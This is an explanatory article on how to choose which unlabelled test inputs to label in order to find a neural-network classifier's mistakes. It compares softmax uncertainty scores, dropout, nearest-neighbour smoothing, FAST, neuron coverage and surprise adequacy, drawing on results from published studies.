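# Choosing which test inputs to label for a neural-network classifier, and comparing the methods that choose them

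## Finding a classifier's mistakes when labels are expensive

Test-input prioritisation helps people find a trained classifier's mistakes without checking all of its answers by hand. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to an animal species or a film review to "positive" or "negative". Teams that train classifiers often collect far more new inputs than they can pay people to check. Prioritisation orders those inputs so that people first check the ones the classifier has probably got wrong.

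The simplest methods for ordering inputs use only the probabilities that the classifier already outputs. Researchers have since proposed many complex methods, which compare inputs with the training data, train a second model to predict mistakes, or select inputs of different kinds. Researchers still disagree about whether these methods find more mistakes than the simple ones, and about when to trust a reported improvement.

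### From an input to a predicted class

The classifiers in this literature are mostly deep neural networks. A network passes an input through a series of layers made of small computing units, called neurons. Each neuron combines the values it receives, using weights fixed during training, and hands the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

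$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, gives a photograph the raw scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here "cat".

This calculation doesn't check whether the prediction is right. The 0.67 comes from the same weights that may have produced a mistake, and a network can assign a very high probability to a wrong class. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a slightly altered picture that any person would take for an ostrich but that a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence. To find out whether a prediction is right, somebody has to look at the input and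 write down its true class, called its label. Byun and colleagues point out that this step can rarely be automated, because a program that could reliably supply the right answer would make the network unnecessary.

Labels cost much more than inputs. ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures in more than 20,000 categories, took over 49,000 workers about nine years to label, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019). Several annotators often have to cross-check the same input, and fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. Running the network over all the unlabelled inputs costs little by comparison, and *DeepGini* treats that cost as negligible.

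### The vocabulary, and what is at stake

The model under test is the trained classifier whose mistakes the team wants to find. The pool is the set of unlabelled inputs the team chooses from, and the labelling budget is how many of them it can afford to label, given as a count or as a share of the pool.

A failure is an input that the model under test misclassifies, and a fault is an underlying cause that may produce many failures. If a network was trained on hardly any night-time photographs and misclassifies 300 of them, there are 300 failures and perhaps a single fault. Two sets of labelled inputs with equal numbers of failures can therefore expose very different numbers of faults, and *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calls failure counts "highly misleading" for comparing methods. Much of the literature uses "fault" for every misclassified input, so a paper that reports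 900 faults may have found 900 failures with far fewer causes. The name of the task also varies, and the survey *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues) found 14 terms for it in 46 papers.

Prioritisation orders the whole pool so that likely failures come first. Formally, it looks for the permutation of the pool that scores highest on a measure of how early the failures appear. Selection chooses a subset that fits the budget. A team can turn any ordering into a selection by labelling from the top until the budget runs out, but some selection methods choose a group of inputs for its variety and don't rank the inputs within it. An ordering is useful when the budget is uncertain, because if labelling stops early, the team has already labelled the inputs ranked most likely to fail.

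The order in which a team labels inputs can greatly affect how many failures it finds. Suppose a model gets 5% of a pool of 10,000 inputs wrong, which makes 500 failures, and the team can label 100 inputs. If the team picks them at random, it should expect to find about 5 failures, though chance will often move that to 3 or 7. A perfect ordering would put all 500 failures first, so all 100 labelled inputs would be failures. The hit rate, the share of labelled inputs that are failures, is therefore about 5% for random selection and 100% for a perfect ordering, and real methods fall between the two.

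*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, of which the model under test misclassified 1,196. It labels the photographs in the order given by DeepGini, a simple score computed from the softmax probabilities. The first 2,348 labels revealed 945 failures, a hit rate of 40%. A random choice of the same size would have found about 280, while a perfect ordering would have found all 1,196 with 1,196 labels.

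### Three goals that need different labels

Teams label part of a pool for different reasons, and the best inputs to label depend on the reason. A team looking for failures wants the subset on which the model under test does worst. To estimate accuracy, it wants a subset on which the model does about as well as on the whole pool. If it means to retrain the model, it wants the labelled inputs that will most improve accuracy on data outside the subset. (Hu and colleagues add model selection, where the labels serve to pick the best of several trained models.)

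The first two goals conflict. In the example above, a perfect ordering yields 100 labelled inputs that are all failures, so the accuracy measured on them is 0%, although the model's true accuracy is 95%. The random sample finds few failures, but its accuracy estimate is usually within a few percentage points of the truth.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the three goals conflict by judging 15 selection methods on each goal, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. Over the paper's 22 classification settings, DSA, which favours inputs whose internal activations lie unusually far from those of the training data, found the most failures, an average of 105 from an average of 125 labels. Random choice found about 16. But the accuracy estimate from DSA's labels was off by 73 percentage points, the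 largest error of any method, while the estimate from random choice was off by about 2. Retraining on DSA's choices lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average. The largest average gain from retraining, 4.37 points, came from a method that picks inputs that together exercise each neuron over as much of its range as possible, but this method is poor at finding failures.

The large gains from retraining came mainly from pools with adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a model. On ordinary test data, the gains were small for every method and sometimes negative. The gap between finding failures and estimating accuracy is far too wide for this kind of qualification to matter. Calling one method "better" therefore means little until the goal is stated. Below, the goal is finding failures unless the text names another.

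### From software tests to neural networks

Software engineers were ordering tests before researchers applied the idea to neural networks. When programmers change software, they rerun its tests to check that nothing else has broken. These test suites grow until running every test is impractical. Yoo and Harman (2010) surveyed three remedies: minimisation removes redundant tests, selection keeps those relevant to the recent change, and prioritisation orders the tests to reveal faults early. A common way to prioritise is by code coverage. One version starts with the tests that execute the most program statements, and another repeatedly picks the test that executes the most statements not covered by the tests already picked.

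The analogy with neural networks is imperfect because the scarce resource is the human who supplies the right answer, not machine time. Coverage also does not carry over easily. Researchers defined measures that treat neurons somewhat like program statements, but Feng and colleagues observed that under one of them every input covers the same share of the neurons, so that measure cannot rank inputs.

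In January 2019, Byun and colleagues instead tried ranking the inputs by three signals from the network's own computation: confidence, uncertainty and surprise. For confidence, they used the entropy of the softmax probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. For uncertainty, they ran each input through the network 10 or 100 times, switching off a random part of the neurons each time (dropout), and measured the uncertainty that remained in the pooled predictions. For surprise, they used DSA.

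Their main test used four networks of different designs, all trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. To score an ordering, they plotted the number of failures found against the number of inputs labelled and calculated the area under that curve as a percentage of the area under the curve of a perfect ordering.

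| Network | Accuracy on test images | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 100 runs | Surprise (DSA), last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 |
| B | 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 |
| C | 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 |
| D | 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 |

The abstract wrongly describes these scores as the percentage of inputs correctly flagged. A random order would score about 51 on network A and 58 on network D, not zero, because it also finds failures as it works through the pool. All three signals did far better than that. They also did about equally well, and the columns never differ by more than 1.3 points on the same network, although softmax entropy needs one run per input, dropout needs 100, and DSA has to compare each input with stored activations from the training data. Using the last two layers for DSA did not help overall, and on network B it lowered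 the score by almost four points.

Byun and colleagues also tested two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line, using images from a flight simulator. These networks output numbers rather than classes, so a failure meant an error above a fixed threshold, and only the dropout signal applied. It scored 86.16 and 77.56 with 100 runs, and about three points less with 10. In both experiments the rankings were worse for the less accurate networks, which are the ones most in need of testing.

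Retraining gave less consistent results. The experiment added 600 high-priority images to each digit network's training data and compared this with adding 600 random ones. Networks A and B gained more from the prioritised images under every signal. Network D reached 90.57% accuracy with random images, higher than with softmax entropy (89.93%) or either dropout version, but lower than with DSA (about 92%). The paper concludes that random sampling suits weaker models better, which its DSA figures only partly support. The retraining was not repeated enough times to test for chance differences, and the paper calls the result preliminary.

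DeepGini followed in March 2019. Its score is one minus the sum of the squared softmax probabilities, so an input with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) ranks ahead of one with (0.9, 0.1). Feng and colleagues compared it with orderings based on neuron coverage and found that it was more effective and needed less computation. In this literature, "uncertainty baselines" are DeepGini, entropy and a few similar ranking scores computed from the softmax probabilities alone. Researchers were still comparing new methods with DeepGini in 2026.

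### What a tester does

With any of these methods, the work runs roughly as follows.

1. The tester settles the goal and assembles a pool that resembles the data the model will meet in use.
2. The tester runs the model under test on the whole pool and stores each input's predicted class and softmax probabilities, plus internal activations if the method needs them.
3. The method gives every input a score, and the tester sorts the pool by it. A selection method may return an unordered subset instead.
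4. People label inputs from the top of the list. The tester compares each label with the stored prediction and records a failure wherever the two differ.
5. Labelling ends when the budget runs out, or earlier if new failures have become too rare to justify the cost.
6. The tester examines the failures for common causes, and may add the labelled inputs to the training data.
7. To judge the ranking, the tester compares its hit rate with that of a small random sample from the same pool. If 40 of the 100 top-ranked inputs are failures and the random sample points to an error rate of 5%, the ranking has done about eight times better than chance.

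The tester does not know how many failures remain among the unlabelled inputs, and so cannot tell how close the ranking came to perfect. Researchers measure this on datasets that already have labels, by hiding the labels from the method and then using them to count all the failures.

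## Ranking inputs by how unsure the model is

Of the signs that a prediction may be wrong, the model's output probabilities take the least computation to obtain. A prediction with a probability of 0.51 is more likely to be wrong than one with 0.99. Four scores use this pattern to rank inputs. Each reduces an input's softmax probabilities to a single number, and the tester labels the inputs with the highest numbers first.

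### Four scores from the same probabilities

Here $p_{(1)}$ is the highest class probability the model gives an input, and $p_{(2)}$ is the second highest. The last two columns show the scores for two inputs to a four-class model. Input A has probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01, 0), and input B has (0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15).

| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
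| One minus the margin | $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$ | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$ | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The margin ranks A first because A's top two classes are almost tied. The other three scores rank B first because its top probability is lower and the remaining probability is spread over three classes. Papers also call the top-probability score MaxP or vanilla softmax, and they call the margin the prediction-confidence score.

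Suppose the probabilities were exactly right, so that inputs with A's output belonged to the top class half the time. A would then be a failure with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.55, so B should be ranked first. One minus the top probability would be the best possible score, since it would equal each input's chance of being a failure. DeepGini instead gives the chance that two classes drawn at random according to the probabilities differ. Feng and colleagues derived it from measures of how mixed, or "impure", a set is.

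Real probabilities are not exact, so researchers have to measure which score works best. They count every failure as a fault and usually report APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which is higher when failures come earlier in the ordering. A random order scores about 50%. A perfect order scores 100% minus half the model's error rate, or 85% for a model that gets 30% of the pool wrong.

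*In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023) computes all four scores for 15 ten-class image classifiers. On nominal pools (ordinary test data), the best and worst scores were within 0.8 points of APFD of each other on every classifier. A likely reason is that inputs such as B are uncommon. Li and colleagues base their own method on the assumption that modern, accurate networks concentrate the probability on two classes. Where that holds, the four scores should rank inputs similarly, because with only two classes they always give the same order.

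To see why, let $q$ be the smaller of the two probabilities, so that $q$ lies between 0 and ½ and the larger one is $1-q$. The four scores become:

- one minus the top probability: $q$
- one minus the margin: $1 - \big((1-q) - q\big) = 2q$
- DeepGini: $1 - (1-q)^2 - q^2 = 2q(1-q)$
- entropy: $-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$

Their slopes are $1$, $2$, $2-4q$ and $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, all positive when $q$ is below ½. Every score therefore rises with $q$, so sorting by any of them gives the same order as sorting by $q$.

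On two-class tasks, all four scores rank inputs in the same order, which explains a row of identical figures in a replication of the DeepGini experiments. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, included film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. All four scores reached an APFD of 73.52% on the original reviews and 68.93% once the pool also held reviews with typos and wrongly substituted words. Because the rankings are the same, each row of equal figures counts as a single result. Feng and colleagues had also considered entropy and chose DeepGini as the simpler score but, as Weiss and Tonella point out, did not compare the two in an experiment.

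### Monte Carlo dropout

A single run of the network gives one set of probabilities and no indication of how stable they are. Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty signal that Byun and colleagues tried in 2019, gives that indication by running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, which engineers normally do only during training. The tester runs the same input $M$ times, gets $M$ slightly different probability vectors $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, and averages them into $\bar p$.

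The entropy of the average then splits into two parts, a decomposition that Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, use for Monte Carlo dropout and several other methods:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The first term is the average entropy of the single runs. The second measures how much the runs disagree, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If every run returns (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.69, and all of it comes from the first term. If half the runs return (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), the average and the total are the same as before, but 0.37 of the total now comes from the second term. Researchers interpret the first term as ambiguity in the input and the second as a gap in what the network has learned.

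Weiss and Tonella ran the network 200 times per input, and prioritising a pool of handwritten digits took 221 seconds, against about one second for DeepGini. The extra runs did not reliably improve the ranking. Dropout ranked better than DeepGini when the pool included corrupted digits (90.59% against 87.80%), but on the original film reviews it reached only 60.38%, 13 points below the plain scores. Part of the reason may be that they scored each input by the share of runs that disagreed with the most common answer. With two classes, this share can take only 101 values, and all inputs on which the 200 runs agree tie at zero.

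### The confident mistake, and what calibration can change

All four scores miss inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Bao and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that their network classified as a bird with 99% probability, and one of a truck that it classified as a cat with 99%. For such an input, one minus the top probability is 0.01, DeepGini is about 0.02, and the margin and entropy are also close to their minimum. All four scores therefore put the input near the end of the list, among thousands of correct predictions with equally high probabilities, and a team with a small budget never labels it. Combining the scores does not help, because a high top probability makes all of them low.

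Such mistakes are a known weakness of deep networks. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) describe these networks as "often poorly calibrated" and warn that a wrong diagnosis to which a network assigns a high probability could lead to the wrong treatment. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. An overconfident network is right less often than its probabilities imply.

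The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides all raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ on separate labelled data so that the probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them, but the predicted class stays the same.

More accurate probabilities do not necessarily give a better ordering. If a correction applies the same increasing function to every top probability, for example turning each 0.99 into 0.90 and each 0.70 into 0.60, the ordering by top probability does not change. Temperature scaling does this when there are two classes. With three or more, it can change the order, because the new top probability also depends on how the rest is split among the other classes. Suppose one input has probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01)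 and another has (0.62, 0.19, 0.19). The first input ranks as more uncertain because its top probability is lower. With $T = 2$ the top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.47, so the second input ranks as more uncertain.

No correction of this type can separate a confident mistake from a correct prediction with the same output. If a horse misclassified as a bird and a real bird produce the same probabilities, any formula that uses only those probabilities gives both the same score. Telling them apart requires other information. Two methods that build on the simple scores get it from the model's predictions on similar inputs and from the features inside the network. Li and colleagues classify both as calibration, but each uses information that temperature scaling does not.

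### Smoothing with the nearest neighbours

Bao and colleagues noticed that the five images in the pool most similar to their misclassified horse were also horses, and that the network classified each of them correctly with a probability of at least 99%. In the reverse case, the network classified an aeroplane correctly with a probability of only 32%, but its five neighbours, also aeroplanes, with probabilities between 96% and 99%. Nearest-neighbour smoothing uses such differences between an image and its neighbours to adjust the image's probabilities before scoring.

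1. The tester runs the model on the whole pool and stores the softmax probabilities and a feature vector for each input. The vector can come from an inner layer of the model under test or from a separate network that learned from unlabelled images.
2. A program computes the distance between the feature vectors of every two inputs. Bao and colleagues use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.
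3. For each input the program finds the $k$ nearest others in the pool and averages their probabilities into $p_{N}$. The default is $k = 10$.
4. It mixes this average with the input's own probabilities $p$, so that $\hat p = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\, p_{N}$. The default is $\alpha = 0.5$.
5. It computes DeepGini or another of the four scores from $\hat p$ and sorts the pool.

For the horse, the mixture gives about 0.5 to "bird" and 0.5 to "horse", and DeepGini jumps from 0.02 to about 0.5. The aeroplane's top probability rises from 0.32 to 0.65, so it moves down the list. The formula for DeepGini, written $G$, shows where the change comes from when $\alpha = 0.5$:

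$$G(\hat p) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,G(p) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,G(p_{N}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_c p_c\, p_{N,c}\Big)$$

The last term is large when an input's prediction conflicts with those of its neighbours, even if every probability involved is high.

Bao and colleagues also say this term makes the chosen inputs more varied, because it penalises an input whose neighbours the tester has already selected. But their algorithm computes every score once, before it selects anything, so earlier selections cannot lower a later score. The method can also rank failures low when one fault causes many similar ones. If a network assigns high probability to the same wrong class for 300 night-time photographs, the neighbours of each photograph are wrong in the same way, and smoothing leaves all 300 near the bottom of the ranking.

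Bao and colleagues trained three networks on each of five sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). The networks' accuracies ranged from 54% to 97%. The table gives the average gain in APFD over the four plain scores on nominal pools.

| Dataset | Features from the model under test | Features from a separate network |
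|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +2.09 | +1.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.73 | +0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | +1.38 | +5.13 |
| SVHN | +4.10 | +0.76 |
| STL-10 | +0.27 | +6.10 |

The average gain is always positive, but whether it is large enough to matter depends on the source of the features. On STL-10 the model's own features add almost nothing. Those networks are only about 54% accurate, so their features are unsurprisingly a poor guide to which images are alike. The gains on corrupted pools averaged 2.19 points with the model's own features and 0.49 with separate ones. On adversarial pools the model's own features added 3.26 points on average, but separate features could lower the score sharply. For one house-number network, they reduced DeepGini's APFD from 66.60 to 45.48, worse than a random order.

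Bao and colleagues leave the choice of features to future work, so a tester has no rule for choosing them in advance. Their best results therefore overstate what a tester can expect. They report that smoothing beat the plain scores and surprise adequacy on all 15 networks on nominal pools, but they count only the best of eight versions (two sources of features, four scores) for each network. The other settings matter less. Between 5 and 20 neighbours usually gave the best results, and an equal mixture did better than the neighbours alone.

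Smoothing needs no labels and no training if the features come from the model under test, but the number of distances grows with the square of the pool size. The digit pool of 41,200 images has about 850 million pairs. Bao and colleagues report that smoothing this pool took 18 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Dropping features that inflate the probability

The second method, *FAST*, comes from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), who suspected that confident mistakes come partly from features that hardly matter when the network is right. In two networks, they measured how much each feature in a late layer contributed to the top probability. The features that contributed least to confident correct predictions could still contribute a good deal to confident mistakes. Removing those features should therefore lower the top probability when the network is wrong and change it little when the network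 is right.

The preparation takes place once for each model:

1. The tester picks a late layer. For each class $c$, a program collects training examples that the model classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9.
2. The program sets one feature of the layer to zero, leaves the others alone, and measures how far the average probability of class $c$ falls on those examples. The fall is the feature's contribution to the class. It then repeats this for every feature.
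3. For each class, the program marks the features with the lowest contributions for removal. A share of 3–10% generally worked well.

Ranking the pool then takes three steps:

1. The program runs an input through the model and notes the predicted class.
2. It sets the features marked for that class to zero and recomputes only the layers that follow, which gives a new set of probabilities.
3. It computes DeepGini from the new probabilities and sorts the pool by the result.

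Dropout also sets parts of the network to zero, but at random and many times. FAST removes a fixed set of features for each class and needs only one extra, partial run per input. Chen and colleagues compared these methods on eight networks, two for each of four image datasets. The table gives each method's average APFD and average time for 10,000 inputs, including preparation.

| Method | Nominal pools | Corrupted pools | Seconds |
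|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 82.95 | 71.18 | under 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 82.32 | 71.22 | 1,144 |
| Nearest-neighbour smoothing | 83.87 | 72.39 | 368 |
| FAST | 85.43 | 73.61 | 122 |

FAST had the highest score on all eight nominal pools and on seven of the eight corrupted ones, and smoothing had the highest on the other. FAST's lead over DeepGini on nominal pools ranged from 1.4 points on digits to 4.3 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues report that its advantage over the plain scores is more than 13% at small budgets. About 99 of the 122 seconds are preparation, so a second pool for the same model takes much less time. The run time for smoothing is far above the one from Bao and colleagues, even though the pool is smaller, so run times evidently depend a great deal on the code and the hardware.

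The gains are smaller on text and audio than on images. FAST raised APFD from 69.65 to 70.47 on film reviews and from 88.49 to 89.40 on spoken commands, while smoothing added less than 0.05 points on either. Chen and colleagues suggest that features of text and sound are more entangled, which would make it harder to find features that are safe to remove.

Further tests support the idea that it matters which features are removed. At a removal rate of 5%, choosing features at random, by the size of their activations, or by how often they were active gave a lower APFD than removing those with the smallest measured contribution. FAST sometimes did worse than no removal when applied to an early layer, and APFD dropped sharply when it removed too many features, presumably because correct predictions lost probability too.

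The best removal rate varied from model to model, and this weakens the case for FAST somewhat. The recommended range of 3–10% comes from curves of APFD on the test data, and nobody can draw such a curve for a pool without labels. Smoothing ran with the default settings from its own paper. A tester who applies FAST to a new model has to pick a rate within the range and may lose part of the reported gain. FAST also needs training data and access to the inside of the network, whereas DeepGini needs only the output. (The scores of both methods in a 2026 comparison come with the other large comparisons, below.)

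### Whether costlier estimates flag more mistakes

Machine-learning researchers have many other ways to estimate uncertainty, most of which take more computation than a softmax score. In November 2026 Hofman and colleagues compared 23 of them with an unmodified network on selective prediction, a task in which the model skips its most uncertain inputs and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. Plotting accuracy against the share of inputs skipped gives a curve, and the area under it is larger when the inputs the model would misclassify are skipped early. Prioritisation needs the same ordering, but the tester labels the most uncertain inputs instead of skipping them.

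The main test used ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and a standard network, ResNet50, with three runs per method.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 runs | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.997 |

Six of the 23 methods beat the unmodified network on ImageNet, two tied with it and 15 did worse. Five of the six winners combine the predictions of several networks or of many random samples of a network's weights. The sixth, which scored 0.928, changes how the network is trained but uses ordinary softmax entropy for this task. Temperature scaling, a calibration method, leaves every predicted class unchanged, so its lower score on ImageNet points to a worse ordering of the inputs.

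The ensemble's lead of 0.008 is small given that training on ImageNet took roughly 25 hours for ensembles and three for a single network. Part of the lead probably comes from more accurate predictions rather than better ordering. The benchmark scores each method on its own predictions, and averaging ten networks usually makes those predictions more accurate, which raises the whole curve. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of the ensembles' advantage in another of their tests, on choosing training data, to this effect. A tester, however, wants to find the mistakes of one fixed model. For this purpose, the benchmark gives little reason to replace a softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout, and only a weak one to train an ensemble.

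Hofman and colleagues also compared three formulas on the same networks' averaged predictions: entropy, one minus the top probability, and one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. They call the three "nearly interchangeable" for selective prediction. This is true on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but not always on ImageNet, which has 1,000. For an ImageNet ensemble that needs less compute because ten copies of the last layer share the rest of the network, the error measure (lower is better) was 9.80 with entropy and 7.52 with one minus the top probability. With 1,000 classes, many tiny probabilities can add up to a large share of the entropy, while the top-probability score depends only on their sum.

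## Ranking inputs by how they compare with the training data

Two inputs with the same softmax probabilities can still differ widely in their activations, the hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network's earlier layers compute for each input. Since 2017 researchers have used these activations to look for failures, mostly by comparing them with activations from the training data. Testers need access to the network's activations and, for most of the methods, the training data.

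### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the counterpart of code coverage in software testing. The paper describes a program that alters an image step by step until two networks trained for the same task classify it differently. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. Later variants define coverage differently, and Weiss and Tonella define the main ones as follows.

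| Variant | What an input covers | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation | Each neuron whose activation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.75 | No |
| k-multisection | For each neuron, one of $k$ equal segments of the range its activations had on the training data | Yes |
| Neuron boundary | The region below or above that range, if the activation falls there | Yes |
| Strong activation | Only the region above that range | Yes |
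| Top-k | The $k$ most active neurons in each layer | No |

Neuron coverage allows the same two orderings as code coverage. Total ordering ranks inputs by how many neurons they cover, while additional ordering repeatedly picks the input that covers the most neurons not yet covered. Suppose input A covers neurons 1 to 4, B covers neurons 1 to 3, and C covers neurons 5 and 6. Total ordering gives A, B, C, but additional ordering gives A, C, B because A already covers all of B's neurons.

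The definitions give some reason to doubt these rankings. With k-multisection coverage, an input covers exactly one segment per neuron, or none if the activation falls outside the training range. Total ordering therefore puts inputs with out-of-range activations last, although they are the least like the training data. With additional ordering, a few inputs are enough to reach the maximum on some coverage measures, according to *DeepGD* (2023), and the remaining inputs then can't be ranked because none of them adds coverage.

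Weiss and Tonella tested coverage methods on four tasks, with 100 networks per task, using both nominal pools and pools with corrupted inputs added. Of the 64 average APFD values in their main table for coverage methods, 31 are below the 50% expected from a random order. The coverage values range from 26.5% to 70.4%, while DeepGini's lowest was 68.9%. K-multisection coverage scored 29.8% on the digit pool with corrupted images, which would be expected if it ranked the corrupted images last.

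If a method consistently scored far below 50%, a tester could reverse its ranking and get a useful one. Threshold coverage scored below 50% on all eight pools in these tests, but Li and colleagues measured 67% for it on ordinary house-number images in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, so a tester cannot know in advance whether to reverse its ranking.

Correlation studies also cast doubt on coverage. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) used six combinations of network and image dataset. In preliminary tests they found no statistically significant correlation between a test set's coverage and the share of its inputs that the network misclassified. The diversity measures they favoured did not correlate with that share either, which weakens the result as evidence against coverage. They suspected that large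 numbers of near-identical failures were hiding any relationship, so they counted estimated distinct faults instead. Coverage was still an inadequate guide to faults on natural images. They note that much of the earlier support for coverage came from adversarial inputs, which can push neurons into unusual states without revealing much about ordinary mistakes.

Coverage also takes longer to compute than an output score. On the digit pools, Weiss and Tonella measured 11 to 39 seconds for total ordering and about one second for DeepGini. Additional ordering took up to 12 seconds more than total ordering, and its time grows with the square of the pool size. Weiss and Tonella had to cut k-multisection coverage from the usual 1,000 or more segments to two because the larger versions did not finish in a reasonable time.

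### Surprise adequacy

Coverage records whether an activation crossed a threshold, but not by how much. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) describes a method that keeps this information. The method stores an input's activations, usually from a single layer, as a vector called the activation trace, and scores the input by how unusual its trace is compared with the traces of the training data.

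The likelihood version, LSA, estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new one. Let $a(x)$ be the trace of input $x$, and $T_c$ the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as $x$. $K$ is a bell-shaped function that is largest when its argument is zero. Then

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} K\big(a(x)-a(t)\big)\right)$$

In a crowded region, many terms of the sum are large, so the density is high and LSA is low. The calculation becomes unstable with many neurons, so testers usually drop the neurons whose activations hardly vary over the training data.

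The distance version, DSA, takes three steps:

1. Among the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as $x$, find the one whose trace is closest to that of $x$. Call it $t_1$.
2. Among the training inputs that the network assigns to any other class, find the one closest to $t_1$. Call it $t_2$.
3. Divide the first distance by the second:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x)-a(t_1)\rVert}{\lVert a(t_1)-a(t_2)\rVert}$$

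In both steps, "class" means the class the network predicts. Kim and colleagues write only that $t_1$ "shares the same class", but their equations group the training inputs by the network's predictions. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) make this explicit when they restate the formula in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*. DSA therefore needs no label for the new input and doesn't use the true labels of the training data.

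For example, in a layer with two neurons, each trace is a point in the plane. Suppose the network classifies two training images as cats, with traces at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two as dogs, with traces at (7, 0) and (8, 1). It then classifies three new images as cats.

| Input | Trace | Distance to nearest cat | From that cat to nearest dog | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
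| Q | (4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| R | (−4, 0) | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |

P lies close to the training cats and ranks last. Q lies between the two classes, and R lies on the far side of the cats, away from all the training data. The DSA ratio rises with distance from the predicted class in any direction, so R outranks Q although it is much further from the dogs. This ranking conflicts with Kim and colleagues' description of DSA as a sign of how close an input is to the boundary between classes. If Q were really a dog and the formula used true classes, Q would score 3/5, or 0.60, and rank first, but a tester who already knew the true class would not need the score.

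Surprise helps predict mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs were less accurate on sets of the most surprising images than on random sets. But surprise ranked inputs less well than the output probabilities did in Weiss and Tonella's tests, where DSA trailed DeepGini on all eight pools, by 0.9 to 18 points of APFD. LSA scored 49.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, no better than chance. An oddly drawn 7, for example, may lie far from every 7 in the training data and still be easy to classify. DSA did better in other studies, roughly matching softmax entropy in the digit tests by Byun and colleagues and finding the most failures in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

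The choice of layer could account for some of this disagreement. Kim and colleagues used surprise to separate ordinary digits from digits altered by a particular attack, and scored the separation on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. LSA scored 99.6% with activations from one layer and 38.0% with activations from the last hidden layer of the same network. DSA was steadier on digits, but on CIFAR-10 its score for that attack ranged from 79% to 95% depending on the layer. No layer was best for every attack, and a tester with an unlabelled pool cannot check which one suits it. (Some papers also sort the scores into coverage buckets before ranking, which gives a different ordering from the scores themselves.)

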